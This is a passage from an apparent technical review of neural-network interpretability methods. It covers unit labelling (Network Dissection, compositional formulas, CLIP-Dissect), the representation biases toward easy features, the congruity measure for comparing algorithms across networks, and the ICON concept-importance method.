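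## Observational studies that match concepts to units

RSA and CKA scores describe whole layers, so researchers who want to label a single unit have to compare its activations with concepts directly. Most studies that do this are observational. Researchers run a network on many inputs, record a unit's activations, and look for the concept that best fits them, without changing anything inside the network.

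### Network Dissection

In 2017, David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, a method for labelling units in image classifiers. It requires images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept, such as water, a bed or the colour blue. In the convolutional networks it was designed for, a unit has a separate activation for each position in a grid over the image, so a researcher can see where in a picture the unit is active. As Mu and Andreas describe it, the procedure has four steps:

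1. Enlarge the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 percent of the unit's activations exceed, over all positions in all images, and count the positions above it as active.
3. For each concept, compute the intersection over union (IoU) between the active positions M and the positions C that people marked with the concept.
4. Give the unit the label with the highest score.

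$$\mathrm{IoU}(M, C) = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|M \cup C|}$$

Suppose a unit is active on 100 image patches. The concept "water" covers 80 patches, and the unit is active on 40 of these. Together the two areas cover 100 + 80 − 40 = 140 patches, so the IoU is 40/140, or about 0.29. The 60 active patches without water and the 40 water patches where the unit is inactive both lower the score.

### Searching for a formula

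Mu and Andreas extended the search from single concepts to logical labels. Their image data had 1,105 concepts, which can form more than ten billion three-concept formulas. They therefore used beam search, which first scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then joins each of these to every other concept with OR, AND or AND NOT, scores the roughly 33,000 results, and again keeps the ten best. It repeats this until the formulas reach the researcher's chosen maximum length.

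In the example, suppose that "river" covers 30 further patches, and that the unit is active on 25 of them. Joining it to "water" with OR gives

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{40 + 25}{140 + 5} = \frac{65}{145} \approx 0.45$$

The score has risen by more than half. The search tries so many formulas that some increase is almost inevitable, but a chance match is unlikely here, and the unit does tend to be active on rivers. If the dataset has 1,000 patches, the unit is active on 60 of the 920 without water. A random 30 of those 920 would include about two active ones, and adding a set like that would lower the IoU to 0.25.

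However, the standard for adding a concept is lower when the existing formula is poor. If a formula has an intersection of I and a union of U, and the new concept adds a active patches and b inactive ones, the score rises whenever

$$\frac{I + a}{U + b} > \frac{I}{U}, \quad \text{that is, whenever} \quad \frac{a}{b} > \frac{I}{U}$$

In Mu and Andreas's image classifier, the best single concept for each unit had an average IoU of only 0.059. At that score, adding a concept with OR raises the IoU even if the unit is inactive on 94 percent of the added area. A 6 percent activation rate is twelve times the rate expected by chance, so the association may be real, but calling the unit a detector of that concept would be misleading.

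A formula that fits well can still have the wrong structure. Perhaps the annotators used "river" for flowing water and "water" for all other water, and the unit responds to both for the same reason. The OR between "water" and "river" then makes up for a missing word in the list of concepts and corresponds to nothing in the unit. Or perhaps the unit has one set of incoming weights for ponds and another for riverbanks. The IoU is 0.45 in both cases. Choosing the formula on half the images and scoring it on the other half would guard against chance matches but would not distinguish these two cases.

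### Scenes and sentences

For images, Mu and Andreas studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 image classifier trained to recognise scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. For one unit, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of only 0.05, and someone who saw only that label would have badly misjudged the unit. A ten-concept formula that included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields raised the IoU to 0.17.

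They inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while the other 40 responded to at least some unrelated things. Of the 88, 50 had formulas whose words were plainly related, such as objects found in bathrooms, and ten had formulas that narrowed a concept, such as water that is not blue. The other 28 seemed to respond to a visual property that the words did not name. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a unit that apparently detects vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. With such a label, the formula might have needed only one concept instead of three.

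Longer formulas also raised the share of labels that belonged to just one unit, from 42 percent with single concepts to 97 percent with three. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that the units are specialised, but the evidence is weak, because with billions of formulas available, 512 units would seldom share one even if their activations differed only slightly.

Their second network classified whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. They studied the 1,024 units in its last hidden layer on 10,000 sentence pairs. Most concepts were the presence of a certain word or part of speech in one of the sentences; others measured how many words the two sentences shared. Another operator grouped a word with its five nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. Here a unit counted as active whenever its activation was above zero.

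Many units followed crude rules. One was active when the hypothesis contained "nobody" (IoU 0.465), and another when "man" appeared in the premise but not the hypothesis. A third unit had a higher IoU, 0.586, but Mu and Andreas describe its role as unclear. Its formula requires a noun in the premise and excludes a few words, so it must be true of nearly every pair. A formula that is always true has an IoU equal to the share of inputs on which the unit is active, so a unit active on 60 percent of the pairs would score 0.6 with a label that gives no information. Network Dissection avoids this by making every unit active over the same small area, but elsewhere researchers need to check how often each unit is active before ranking labels by IoU.

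Mu and Andreas also compared the IoU of each unit's label with the whole network's accuracy on the inputs where that unit was active. Accuracy rose with IoU in the scene classifier (correlation 0.31) but fell in the sentence network (correlation −0.60). They attribute the difference to the available concepts, which suit the first task but not the second. A bed is good evidence of a bedroom, but one word is seldom enough to settle whether two sentences contradict each other, so a unit that a simple word rule describes well is probably relying on a misleading shortcut.

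This is plausible, and it shows that a good match does not make a unit useful. But the correlations do not measure how much any unit helps or harms the network. A unit for swimming pools might be active mainly on pictures that are easy to classify. Accuracy would then be high even if the network ignored the unit.

### Copy-paste examples

To test whether the labels could predict errors, Mu and Andreas used the weights from the last hidden layer to the answers to find units with a large influence on some answer. They read these units' labels and edited inputs by hand to activate or silence the units. One unit that contributed to the answer "swimming hole" had a label for water that is not blue. When they made the water in a picture blue, the classifier's answer changed to "grotto". A unit that contributed to "clean room" also detected igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor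 changed the answer to "clean room".

The same approach worked on sentences. The network correctly classified a premise about three women preparing a meal as entailing "The ladies are cooking". Mu and Andreas then changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which the premise neither entails nor contradicts. The network's output was "contradiction", as expected from the "nobody" unit's label and weights.

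These are better evidence than a high IoU, because the researchers used a label to predict what would happen on an input outside the data that produced the label. However, editing a picture changes many units at once. Making the water blue also fooled several other classifiers trained on the same scenes. Mu and Andreas reasonably attribute this to a bias in the training data, but an edit that also works on networks without this unit is weak evidence about the unit. The igloo edit did not transfer to the other networks, so its success probably depended on something specific to the labelled network, though not necessarily the chosen unit. A more direct test would change the unit's activation without changing the picture. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their labels as causal proof, or the lack of a label as proof that a network does not encode a concept.

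### Weaker activations

The usual threshold discards 99.5 percent of a unit's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides each unit's nonzero activations into five ranges and searches for a three-concept formula for each range. It uses the same kind of scene classifier as Mu and Andreas.

| Range of activation | Average IoU | Units with a default label |
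|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The weakest activations have the best scores, but their labels are mostly lists of colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", that apply to almost every image. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, they got labels of this kind for all five ranges. They conclude that these are default labels, which the search returns when activations have no particular relation to the concepts. A label with an IoU of 0.27 can therefore be less informative than one with an IoU of 0.09. Running the same search on an untrained network is a useful check because it shows which labels the search returns when the network has learned nothing.

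Above the default range, activations of different strengths often had different labels. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another had labels about windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged that only about 15 percent responded to related things at every strength, compared with the 69 percent Mu and Andreas had found using only the strongest activations. Both figures depend on subjective judgements of relatedness. Later layers receive weak activations as well as strong ones, and La Rosa and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the network uses several ranges in its decisions, so a label that holds only for the strongest 0.5 percent of activations may leave out much of a unit's role.

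### Finding the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula because it cannot return to a candidate it has discarded. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* fixes this with a search that calculates, for each partial formula, an upper limit on the IoU that any extension of it could reach. The search discards a partial formula only if this limit is below a score that some other formula is certain to reach, so it never loses the best formula. On images where the concepts often overlap, this took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as the original beam search.

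Beam search returned a formula other than the best one for 9 percent of the units in the image classifier ResNet-18, 23 percent in AlexNet and 39 percent in DenseNet. In most of these cases, the best formula contained different concepts. But for the affected units, using the best formula raised the average IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18 and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet. Formulas with different concepts can thus fit a unit almost equally well, which matters more for interpretation than the small gain in fit.

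Some formulas even had the same score. Beam search labelled one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the improved search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The two differ only for a ball pit in a dining room, which no image in the dataset shows. The paper treats the second formula as correct because the first suggests an exception that nobody has observed. But the second implies that the unit would be active on a ball pit in a dining room, which nobody has observed either. As with the bill and the feathers in the earlier example, the data do not favour either formula. A label guaranteed to be optimal has the best possible score on a given set of images and concepts, but it can still be wrong about the unit.

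### Labels from text embeddings

Marking images pixel by pixel takes a lot of work, and it limits the labels to concepts that someone has marked. CLIP-Dissect, which Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng introduced in 2023, instead uses CLIP, the image-text model that Dreyer and colleagues also used. CLIP scores how well each candidate word fits each image. The method then labels the unit with the word whose scores best match the images that activate the unit most. The candidates can include thousands of ordinary English words. The drawback is that the label depends on CLIP's scores as well as on the unit.

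With so many possible labels, researchers need a way to evaluate them. People have often described the images that most activate a unit, then compared their descriptions with the automatic label. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, point out that this tests whether the label describes those few images, which may not be typical of the unit's behaviour. They propose giving the label to an image generator, producing new pictures of the concept, and checking whether the unit is more active on these than on ordinary control images. Their main score is

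$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the generated image activates the unit more}}{\text{all pairs of a generated and a control image}}$$

A score of 1 means that every generated image activates the unit more than every control image does, and 0.5 is chance level. Kopf and colleagues first checked the method on output units, whose meaning is known because each stands for one answer. The correct labels scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average, and random labels scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

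They then compared three labelling methods on 50 units from a late layer of each of six networks. MILAN writes a free description of the image regions that activate a unit. INVERT picks the concept that the unit best separates from other concepts and does not need marked pixels.

| Network and training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, objects | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
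| ResNet-50, objects | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, objects | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, objects | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, scenes | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, scenes | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

CLIP-Dissect and INVERT did well, although INVERT has an advantage because it chooses labels by the same score used in the evaluation. MILAN was close to chance, partly because it produced descriptions such as "white areas" or "nothing", which are hard to turn into pictures. All the methods did worse on earlier layers, where units may respond to textures and edges that have no convenient name.

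These results show that many labels still fit their units on new images, which an IoU on the original data cannot show. But the AUC tests whether the concept activates the unit and hardly tests whether anything else does. Suppose a unit responds to dogs and even more strongly to cars, and 2 percent of the control images contain cars. The label "dog" can still score 0.98, because dogs activate the unit more than the other 98 percent of the controls do. "Poodle" could score just as well. IoU would penalise "dog" for leaving out the active areas on cars, and "poodle" for leaving out those on other dogs.

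A stricter test is to predict a unit's activation on each input from its label. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI did this for the 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) summarises the method. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron from the five text passages that activated it most, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The average score for agreement with the real activations was only 0.15, and about 1,000 neurons scored above 0.8. Explanations written by people also scored poorly. A low score could mean that the explanation was bad or that no short explanation could capture the neuron, so the average does not show how much better labels would help.

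### Tokens that activate a neuron equally

Two studies of GPT-2 XL examined a more basic assumption behind labels, that the inputs that activate a unit resemble one another. Both used the activations that Bills and colleagues had collected. For each of the 6,400 neurons in each of the first two layers, the researchers listed the 100 tokens with the highest average activation in order of activation. They then computed the cosine similarity between each token's embedding (the model's vector for the token before any context) and the next token's.

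*Neuropsychology of AI* (2024), by Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, reports average cosines between token embeddings of 0.38 in the first layer and 0.42 in the second. Pairs with the same activation to two decimal places were no more alike, averaging about 0.38 and 0.41. In one neuron, equally activating pairs included "alcoholism" with "nicotine", but also "Denmark" with "vanilla" and "tobacco" with "Croatia". The study's cutoff of 0.5 for a low cosine is rather arbitrary. The same pairs averaged between 0.53 and 0.59 with three other sets of embeddings, so a researcher would need the cosine between random tokens to judge whether these values are low. The finding about equal activations is more convincing because it compares pairs within the same set of embeddings.

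In their second study, Pichat and colleagues found that neighbouring tokens became more alike as activation increased. In the first layer, the average cosine was 0.36 for the 21 least activating pairs and 0.42 for the 21 most activating. In the second layer, it was 0.39 and 0.46. The most activating pairs were more alike for 76 percent of the neurons in the first layer and 82 percent in the second, but the difference was statistically significant for only 30 and 37 percent.

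Simple geometry can account for both results. Suppose a neuron outputs the dot product of its weights with a token's vector. If the weights are (1, 1), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give 1 although their cosine is 0, so tokens can produce equal activation without being similar. But if all the vectors have length 1, only those that point in nearly the same direction as the weights can produce a very high activation, and these must be similar to each other. Any two vectors that each have a cosine of at least 0.9 with the weights have a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other. If each has a cosine of only 0.5 with the weights, their cosine with each other can be as low as −0.5. This is only a rough model, because GPT-2 XL does more processing before a token reaches these neurons. Pichat and colleagues offer a compatible explanation in which each neuron combines several narrower categories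 from the previous layer, and only the most activating tokens belong to several of them at once.

The studies cover two of the model's 48 layers and average over contexts, so their findings may not apply to neurons that respond to phrases. But they suggest why a label based on a neuron's top few examples can look convincing and still predict the rest of its activations badly.

### What the next layer needs from a label

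At best, these methods show that a unit tends to be active when a concept is present, including on new inputs. But a compositional explanation must also describe how the units jointly produce the output, and logical labels are not enough for this even in the simplest case.

The last layer of Mu and Andreas's sentence network is close to the simplest case, because each answer's score is a weighted sum of the units' activations. For every 1 of activation, the "nobody" unit raises the score for "contradiction" relative to "entailment" by 0.164, and another unit, which is active when the sentences share most of their words, lowers it by 0.064. Suppose the second unit has an activation of 20, which lowers the relative score by 1.28. If the "nobody" unit has an activation of 5, it adds 0.82, and together the two units favour "entailment". If its activation is 30, it adds 4.92, and they favour "contradiction".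 Both labels are equally true in the two cases, so the labels and weights are not enough to predict which answer the units favour.

In earlier layers, the contributions do not simply add up. Suppose a unit in the next layer subtracts the activation of a "blue" unit from that of a "water" unit and outputs the difference if it is positive and zero otherwise. A small increase in the "water" unit's activation then has no effect while the "blue" unit is much more active, which can't be predicted from the two labels.

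Mu and Andreas ask whether formulas could replace units, to rebuild the classifier from concept detectors. Their present formulas seem too inaccurate for this. When La Rosa and colleagues ran Mu and Andreas's search with formulas of three concepts, the average formula covered only 15 percent of the area where its unit was strongly active, and the unit was strongly active on only 18 percent of the area that the formula covered. Some of these mismatches may not affect the classifier's answers, and Mu and Andreas's formulas of ten concepts fit somewhat better. But a replacement would also have to supply the strength of each activation, which a true-or-false formula cannot do.

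## Controlled experiments on networks with known computations

In the studies of single units, nobody could check a label against the right answer because nobody knew what the units computed. In controlled experiments, researchers know part of the answer beforehand. They can train a network on features they defined, build one from an algorithm they wrote, or generate the images themselves so that they know which concepts could have affected the images. They can then test whether a similarity measure recovers what they already know.

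### An easy feature and a hard one

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining 27 inputs were irrelevant. The hard feature can't be determined from only three of the four inputs, because the fourth decides whether the sum is odd. After enough training, the networks reported both features correctly for every list in a held-out test set.

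The features also had the same role at the end of the network, where each output was a weighted sum of activations in the penultimate layer. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly that layer represented a feature by calculating how much of the layer's variance a linear map could predict from the feature's value. Almudévar and Ortega used the same kind of score for reconstructing one layer from another. The easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard feature only about 5 percent. Ordinary training produced this mismatch between the network's geometry and its function, whereas Braun and colleagues had deliberately chosen weights that separated the two.

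The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew most while the network was learning the hard one. By the end, the layer's first two principal components, the directions along which its activations varied most, separated the inputs by the easy feature alone. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still output the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

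Single units showed the same imbalance. Most responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one. A researcher who labeled each unit with its best-matching concept would therefore label almost every unit "easy" and might conclude that the network ignored the hard feature.

Someone who already knew about the hard feature could find it without much trouble. Lampinen and colleagues computed a concept vector for each feature by subtracting the activations they predicted with the feature absent from those they predicted with it present, which is much like taking a difference of averages. In one trained network, adding or subtracting enough of the hard feature's vector reversed the network's answer about that feature for every test input, and changed its answers about the easy feature only when the amount was extremely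 large. The easy feature's vector had the same kind of effect but was needed in larger amounts.

This is good evidence for concept vectors. Each vector had the effect expected from its label, whether or not the other feature was present. This is only a modest version of what a constituent has to do, because the network had separate outputs for the features and never had to combine them. The experiment also depended on a list of concepts that contained "the sum of these four inputs is odd", which few people would think to include unless they had designed the task.

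### Why RSA misses the hard feature

CKA can overlook a unit that varies little, as in the earlier example with variances of 99 and 1, and so can RSA. Let a layer have one unit that outputs 3 when the easy feature is present and another that outputs 1 when the hard feature is present, with 0 otherwise. If all four combinations of features are equally common, the first unit accounts for 90 percent of the layer's variance. Compare this layer with one that has only the easy unit and one that has only the hard unit. The straight-line distances between inputs are:

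| Features present in the two inputs | Layer with both | Easy only | Hard only |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither / hard | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| neither / easy | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| neither / both | 3.16 | 3 | 1 |
| hard / easy | 3.16 | 3 | 1 |
| hard / both | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| easy / both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The layer with both features has an RSA score above 0.99 with the easy-only layer and −0.44 with the hard-only layer. The easy-only layer scores −0.5 with the hard-only layer, so adding a complete representation of the hard feature barely changes the score with the hard-only layer. Yet the next layer can read the hard feature from its unit without error. Scaling the easy unit's output down to 1 would change both scores for the layer with both features to 0.5, even though the next layer could compensate for the scaling.

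Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Networks that had learned both features looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one, and very different from those that had learned only the hard one. Networks trained on several hard features could even look less like one another than like networks trained on easy features of the same inputs, although the easy-feature networks could not do the hard tasks. The 2024 experiments gave similar results when the researchers used cosine instead of Euclidean distance between inputs.

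Neuroscientists often treat the agreement between two people's brains as the most they could expect from a model, assuming that the rest is noise. In the experiment with several hard features, a network that could not do the tasks would have met this standard.

### Learning order and different ways to compute the same thing

Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. Networks learn the easy feature almost immediately, and features learned earlier tend to account for more of the variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

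The rest has to do with how many ways a network can compute a nonlinear feature. A simpler version of the hard feature is whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. One circuit computes this with a unit for "at least one" and a unit for "both", and the next layer subtracts "both" from "at least one". Another circuit has a unit for "only the first" and a unit for "only the second", and the next layer adds them.

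| Inputs | "At least one", "both" | "Only the first", "only the second" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Both circuits give the right answer for every input, but the RSA score between them is about −0.79. The first circuit's layer has the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the second's has the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no function could fully reconstruct either layer from the other. An easy feature doesn't have this problem, because all the simple ways of representing it are equivalent up to a linear map.

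A network may thus contain a lot of activity that helps compute the hard feature without varying directly with the answer. To measure this activity, Lampinen and colleagues gave a separate label to every possible pattern of the inputs that determine a hard feature (sixteen patterns for four inputs) and calculated how much variance the labels explained together. When the network had learned both features at once, the hard feature still explained much less variance than the easy one. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and sometimes the hard feature explained slightly more. This method can overestimate the relevant activity because it includes any variance that depends on those inputs, even if the network doesn't use it. It also requires knowing which inputs matter.

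The RSA score of −0.79 between the two circuits is badly misleading as evidence about what they compute, but it correctly indicates that they compute it differently. A compositional explanation describes how a network works, so some of the low scores between networks trained on the same hard task may have been informative. Lampinen and colleagues knew which function their networks had learned, but not which circuit each one used.

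Researchers also can't simply correct for the bias, because its size and direction vary. In transformers, features accounted for more variance if the model reported them earlier in its output or if they had more possible values. For example, which noun is the subject has more possible values than whether it is plural. Plain convolutional networks favoured colour, the easiest visual feature, but ResNets, whose connections can skip layers, favoured shape, which they learned most slowly. That preference reversed when the images contained three objects and the network had to compare two of them. Fully connected networks trained with Adam, a common training method, and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature by the end.

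### What the strongest signals can still show

Lampinen and colleagues do not conclude that researchers should stop analysing representations. The easy feature does affect the network's answers, and networks with both features resemble easy-only networks because they share a computation. A strong representation can also influence later learning. In the 2024 study, new classifiers trained on existing representations relied more on the easy feature than the hard one when both were equally and highly predictive of the answer.

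They are pessimistic about reaching a *complete* understanding in this way, because researchers will keep finding the features that are easiest to see. Ignoring variance altogether would not help. In the network with two features, the outputs depend on at most two directions in the penultimate layer, so a method that weighted every direction equally would mostly describe activity that does not affect the outputs.

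Interventions establish that a feature matters, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same biased tools. A strong intervention can also hide other causes. If a network recognises dogs by both shape and fur, a large change along the shape direction may determine the answer regardless of fur, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network uses only shape. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour as fully as possible, then looking for what produces each part of it. In their own networks, this would quickly reveal that the strongest signals did not account for the answers about the hard feature.

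### Computing with encrypted numbers

The hard feature was weak but still lay along a direction that a researcher could find. To show that a computation could be much better hidden, Lampinen and colleagues cite homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it.

In a toy version, you choose a secret number, say 101. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, you add it to a random multiple of 101 and a small random even number. To decrypt, you divide by 101 and check whether the remainder is even (0) or odd (1). For example, 714 can stand for 1, since it is 7 × 101 + 6 + 1, and 414 can stand for 0, since it is 4 × 101 + 10 + 0.

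The encrypted numbers add up to 1,128, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 101. This is odd, so it decrypts to 1, correctly indicating that exactly one of the two bits is 1. Their product is 295,596, which leaves a remainder of 70. This is even, so it decrypts to 0, correctly indicating that the bits are not both 1. These two operations are enough to build any logical circuit, though real schemes need enormous numbers and must keep the remainders from growing too large.

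Comparing the encrypted numbers by closeness would reveal nothing useful. The number 413 also stands for 1 (4 × 101 + 8 + 1), so it has the same content as 714 and the opposite content from its neighbour 414. Yet each encrypted bit makes the contribution that the circuit requires, whatever the other bit is. The parts have stable roles and combine systematically, as Fodor and Lepore asked of constituents, but they can't be found by resemblance.

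This argument concerns what is possible and does not suggest that trained networks encrypt anything. Lampinen and colleagues point out that such computation is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why learned systems settle on simpler formats. But the argument does show that a constituent can be present even when no match is found. A sufficiently complicated decoder could recover the parts from the encrypted numbers, but it could equally recover parts from an arbitrary code that assigns an unrelated pattern to every input. The flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues have the same problem.

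### Telling algorithms apart

The best evidence in favour of similarity comes from networks whose algorithms, and not just their functions, are known. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, set out to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what the algorithm is. A raw similarity score is hard to interpret for this purpose, because nobody knows how similar two networks with the same algorithm ought to be. Sun and Toneva therefore compare the difference between two networks with the differences among variants of the same network:

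1. Make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect how it does the task.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's, in whichever direction works less well.
3. Find p₁, the proportion of trials in which the first network is at least as close to its own variant as to the second network, and p₂, the same proportion for the second network.
4. Calculate the *congruity* of the two networks:

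$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|$$

If the networks use the same algorithm, each should be closer to the other about as often as to its own variant, so both proportions should be about 0.5 and the congruity about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, both proportions are 1 and the congruity is 0. Proportions of 0.9 and 0.8 give a congruity of 0.3.

A weakness of the formula is that opposite results cancel. If one network's variants lie close together and the other's are scattered widely around them, p₁ could be 1 and p₂ close to 0. The congruity would again be close to 1, although the two sets of variants are plainly different. Reporting the two proportions separately would be safer.

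For their main test, Sun and Toneva used the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it. Four sort the list and then check different properties. One checks that neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount, for instance, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two algorithms look for duplicates. One of them replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, so (3, 1, 2) becomes (2, 0, 1). The list (1, 2, 2) becomes (0, 1, 1), where the 1 repeats because the original list contains 2 twice.

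They wrote the algorithms in RASP, a programming language whose programs can run as transformers, and produced 100 trained variants of each. The variants had two to six layers and activation vectors with 32 to 2,048 entries. All 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate, so their answers hardly distinguish them.

Congruity did distinguish them. It was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting algorithms and the two that look for duplicates. The intermediate score makes sense because the sorting algorithms share their first step. The result is impressive because networks with quite different architectures were recognisably alike inside when they used the same algorithm. But all the variants of an algorithm came from a single program. Sun and Toneva did not test whether congruity would still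 be high if, for example, two programmers implemented "sort and compare neighbours" in different ways.

Sun and Toneva then studied the language model families GPT-2 and Pythia, using the same name-completion task as Sutter and colleagues ("Kristi gave it to"). Earlier studies had traced the attention heads responsible and found that two sizes of GPT-2 used the same mechanism, while Pythia models of all sizes used a different one. They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of unimportant heads with outputs from a sentence with the names swapped. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them.

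These scores agree with the earlier studies, but GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in architecture and training data, either of which could make their activations less alike. A task that both families solve in the same way would show whether congruity can be high across families. Sun and Toneva also could not fully explain why Pythia's 160-million-weight model was unusually congruent with the medium GPT-2, and its 410-million-weight model with the small one.

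Both tests depended on interventions as well as similarity. Making the variants of GPT-2 and Pythia required knowing which heads are unimportant, which researchers had learned by intervening on them. The variants of the six algorithms came from a training method that rewards a network for responding to interventions as the original program does, which is a way of enforcing causal abstraction. Researchers also can't label a component from high congruity alone. At most, a researcher who has explained a small model can use it to guess that the explanation applies to a larger one, as Sun and Toneva suggest for Pythia.

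### What the theorem establishes

Sun and Toneva also derive limits on how different two algorithms can be, given how similar the networks' layers are. They measure the difference between the algorithms, E, by taking every network that implements one algorithm, finding the nearest network that implements the other, and recording the largest of these distances. The limits hold under five main conditions:

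- For every input, the two networks' outputs differ by less than Δ.
- At each layer of network i, one linear map predicts the output from the activations and another predicts the activations from the output, both with errors below δᵢ, and neither map enlarges distances.
- A change in a network's components changes its layers by at most a fixed multiple, λ.
- The distance between two implementations depends only on activity that one can recover from the layers to within ω.
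- The first network's architecture can also implement the second algorithm in a way that satisfies the second condition.

If D is the distance between the two networks' layers, and κ₁ and κ₂ are the largest distances between two implementations of the same algorithm, then

$$\frac{D - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{\lambda + 1} \;\le\; E \;\le\; \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + 2\omega + D + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$$

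The lower limit provides no information, because it is never above zero and a distance cannot be negative. It therefore cannot serve its purpose of showing that networks with very different layers must have different algorithms. The limit is never above zero because a lemma in Sun and Toneva's proof implies that D cannot exceed δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. By the second condition, one can predict the first network's output from its layers, use this as an approximation of the second network's output, and predict the second network's layers from that. The three errors add up to at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ.

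The upper limit does constrain E, but similarity has little effect on it. Suppose κ₁ and κ₂ are both 0.4, δ₁ and δ₂ are both 0.1, and ω and Δ are both 0.05. D must then lie between 0 and 0.25, and the upper limit on E between 1.15 and 1.40. Even if the layers were perfectly similar, the limit would allow a large difference between the algorithms.

The second condition also fits the experiment poorly. A layer in a sorting network may contain the sorted list, but a list of ten numbers can't be reconstructed from the output "no". Congruity presumably works on these networks because their layers contain much more information than their outputs, and the condition restricts that extra information, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

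### Concepts that could not have affected the image

In the experiments with easy and hard features, the main danger was missing a feature the network used. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, examine the opposite error of finding concepts that have no effect on the network. They generated simple images from a causal model with 100 candidate concepts. Of these, 15 affected the images, 60 were correlated with one of the 15 but had no effect of their own, 22 were unrelated to everything, and 3 affected the correct answer but not the image.

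Changing any of the other 85 concepts while holding everything else fixed would not change the images, so it could not change any activation in a network whose only input is the images. The right importance score for these concepts is therefore zero. For the remaining 15, Rane and colleagues defined the right score as the share of a layer's variance that results from setting the concept to its different values.

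Methods that consider one concept at a time did badly. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, linear probes came to assign 8 to 12 times as much importance to the irrelevant ones. Some increase is unavoidable with such methods. If a relevant concept explains 20 percent of a layer's variance, a concept correlated with it at 0.6 will explain 0.6² × 20 = 7.2 percent by itself, even if it has nothing to do with the image.

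Rane and colleagues propose ICON, a method that considers all the concepts together by looking for combinations of concepts that vary with combinations of activations. When several concepts could explain the same variance, ICON attributes it to the one with the largest weight in the combination, and it reports how much variance remains unexplained. With ICON, the importance of irrelevant concepts rose by a factor of at most 1.2. Its error (where 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement with the right scores) was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two layers before the output, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. At the output, a standard regression method did slightly better than ICON.

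In a second experiment, on a more realistic network, Rane and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs of skin conditions, then tested it on photographs with an added dark circular border like that of a microscope. The classifier had never seen this border in training, so it could not have learned to treat it as a sign of melanoma. Even when they added the border mostly to pictures of melanoma, ICON gave it less than 1 percent of the importance in the last two layers, while a linear probe gave it up to 12 percent. When they trained other classifiers on pictures in which the border did indicate melanoma, ICON's score for the border at the output rose with the classifier's reliance on it, to 43 percent.

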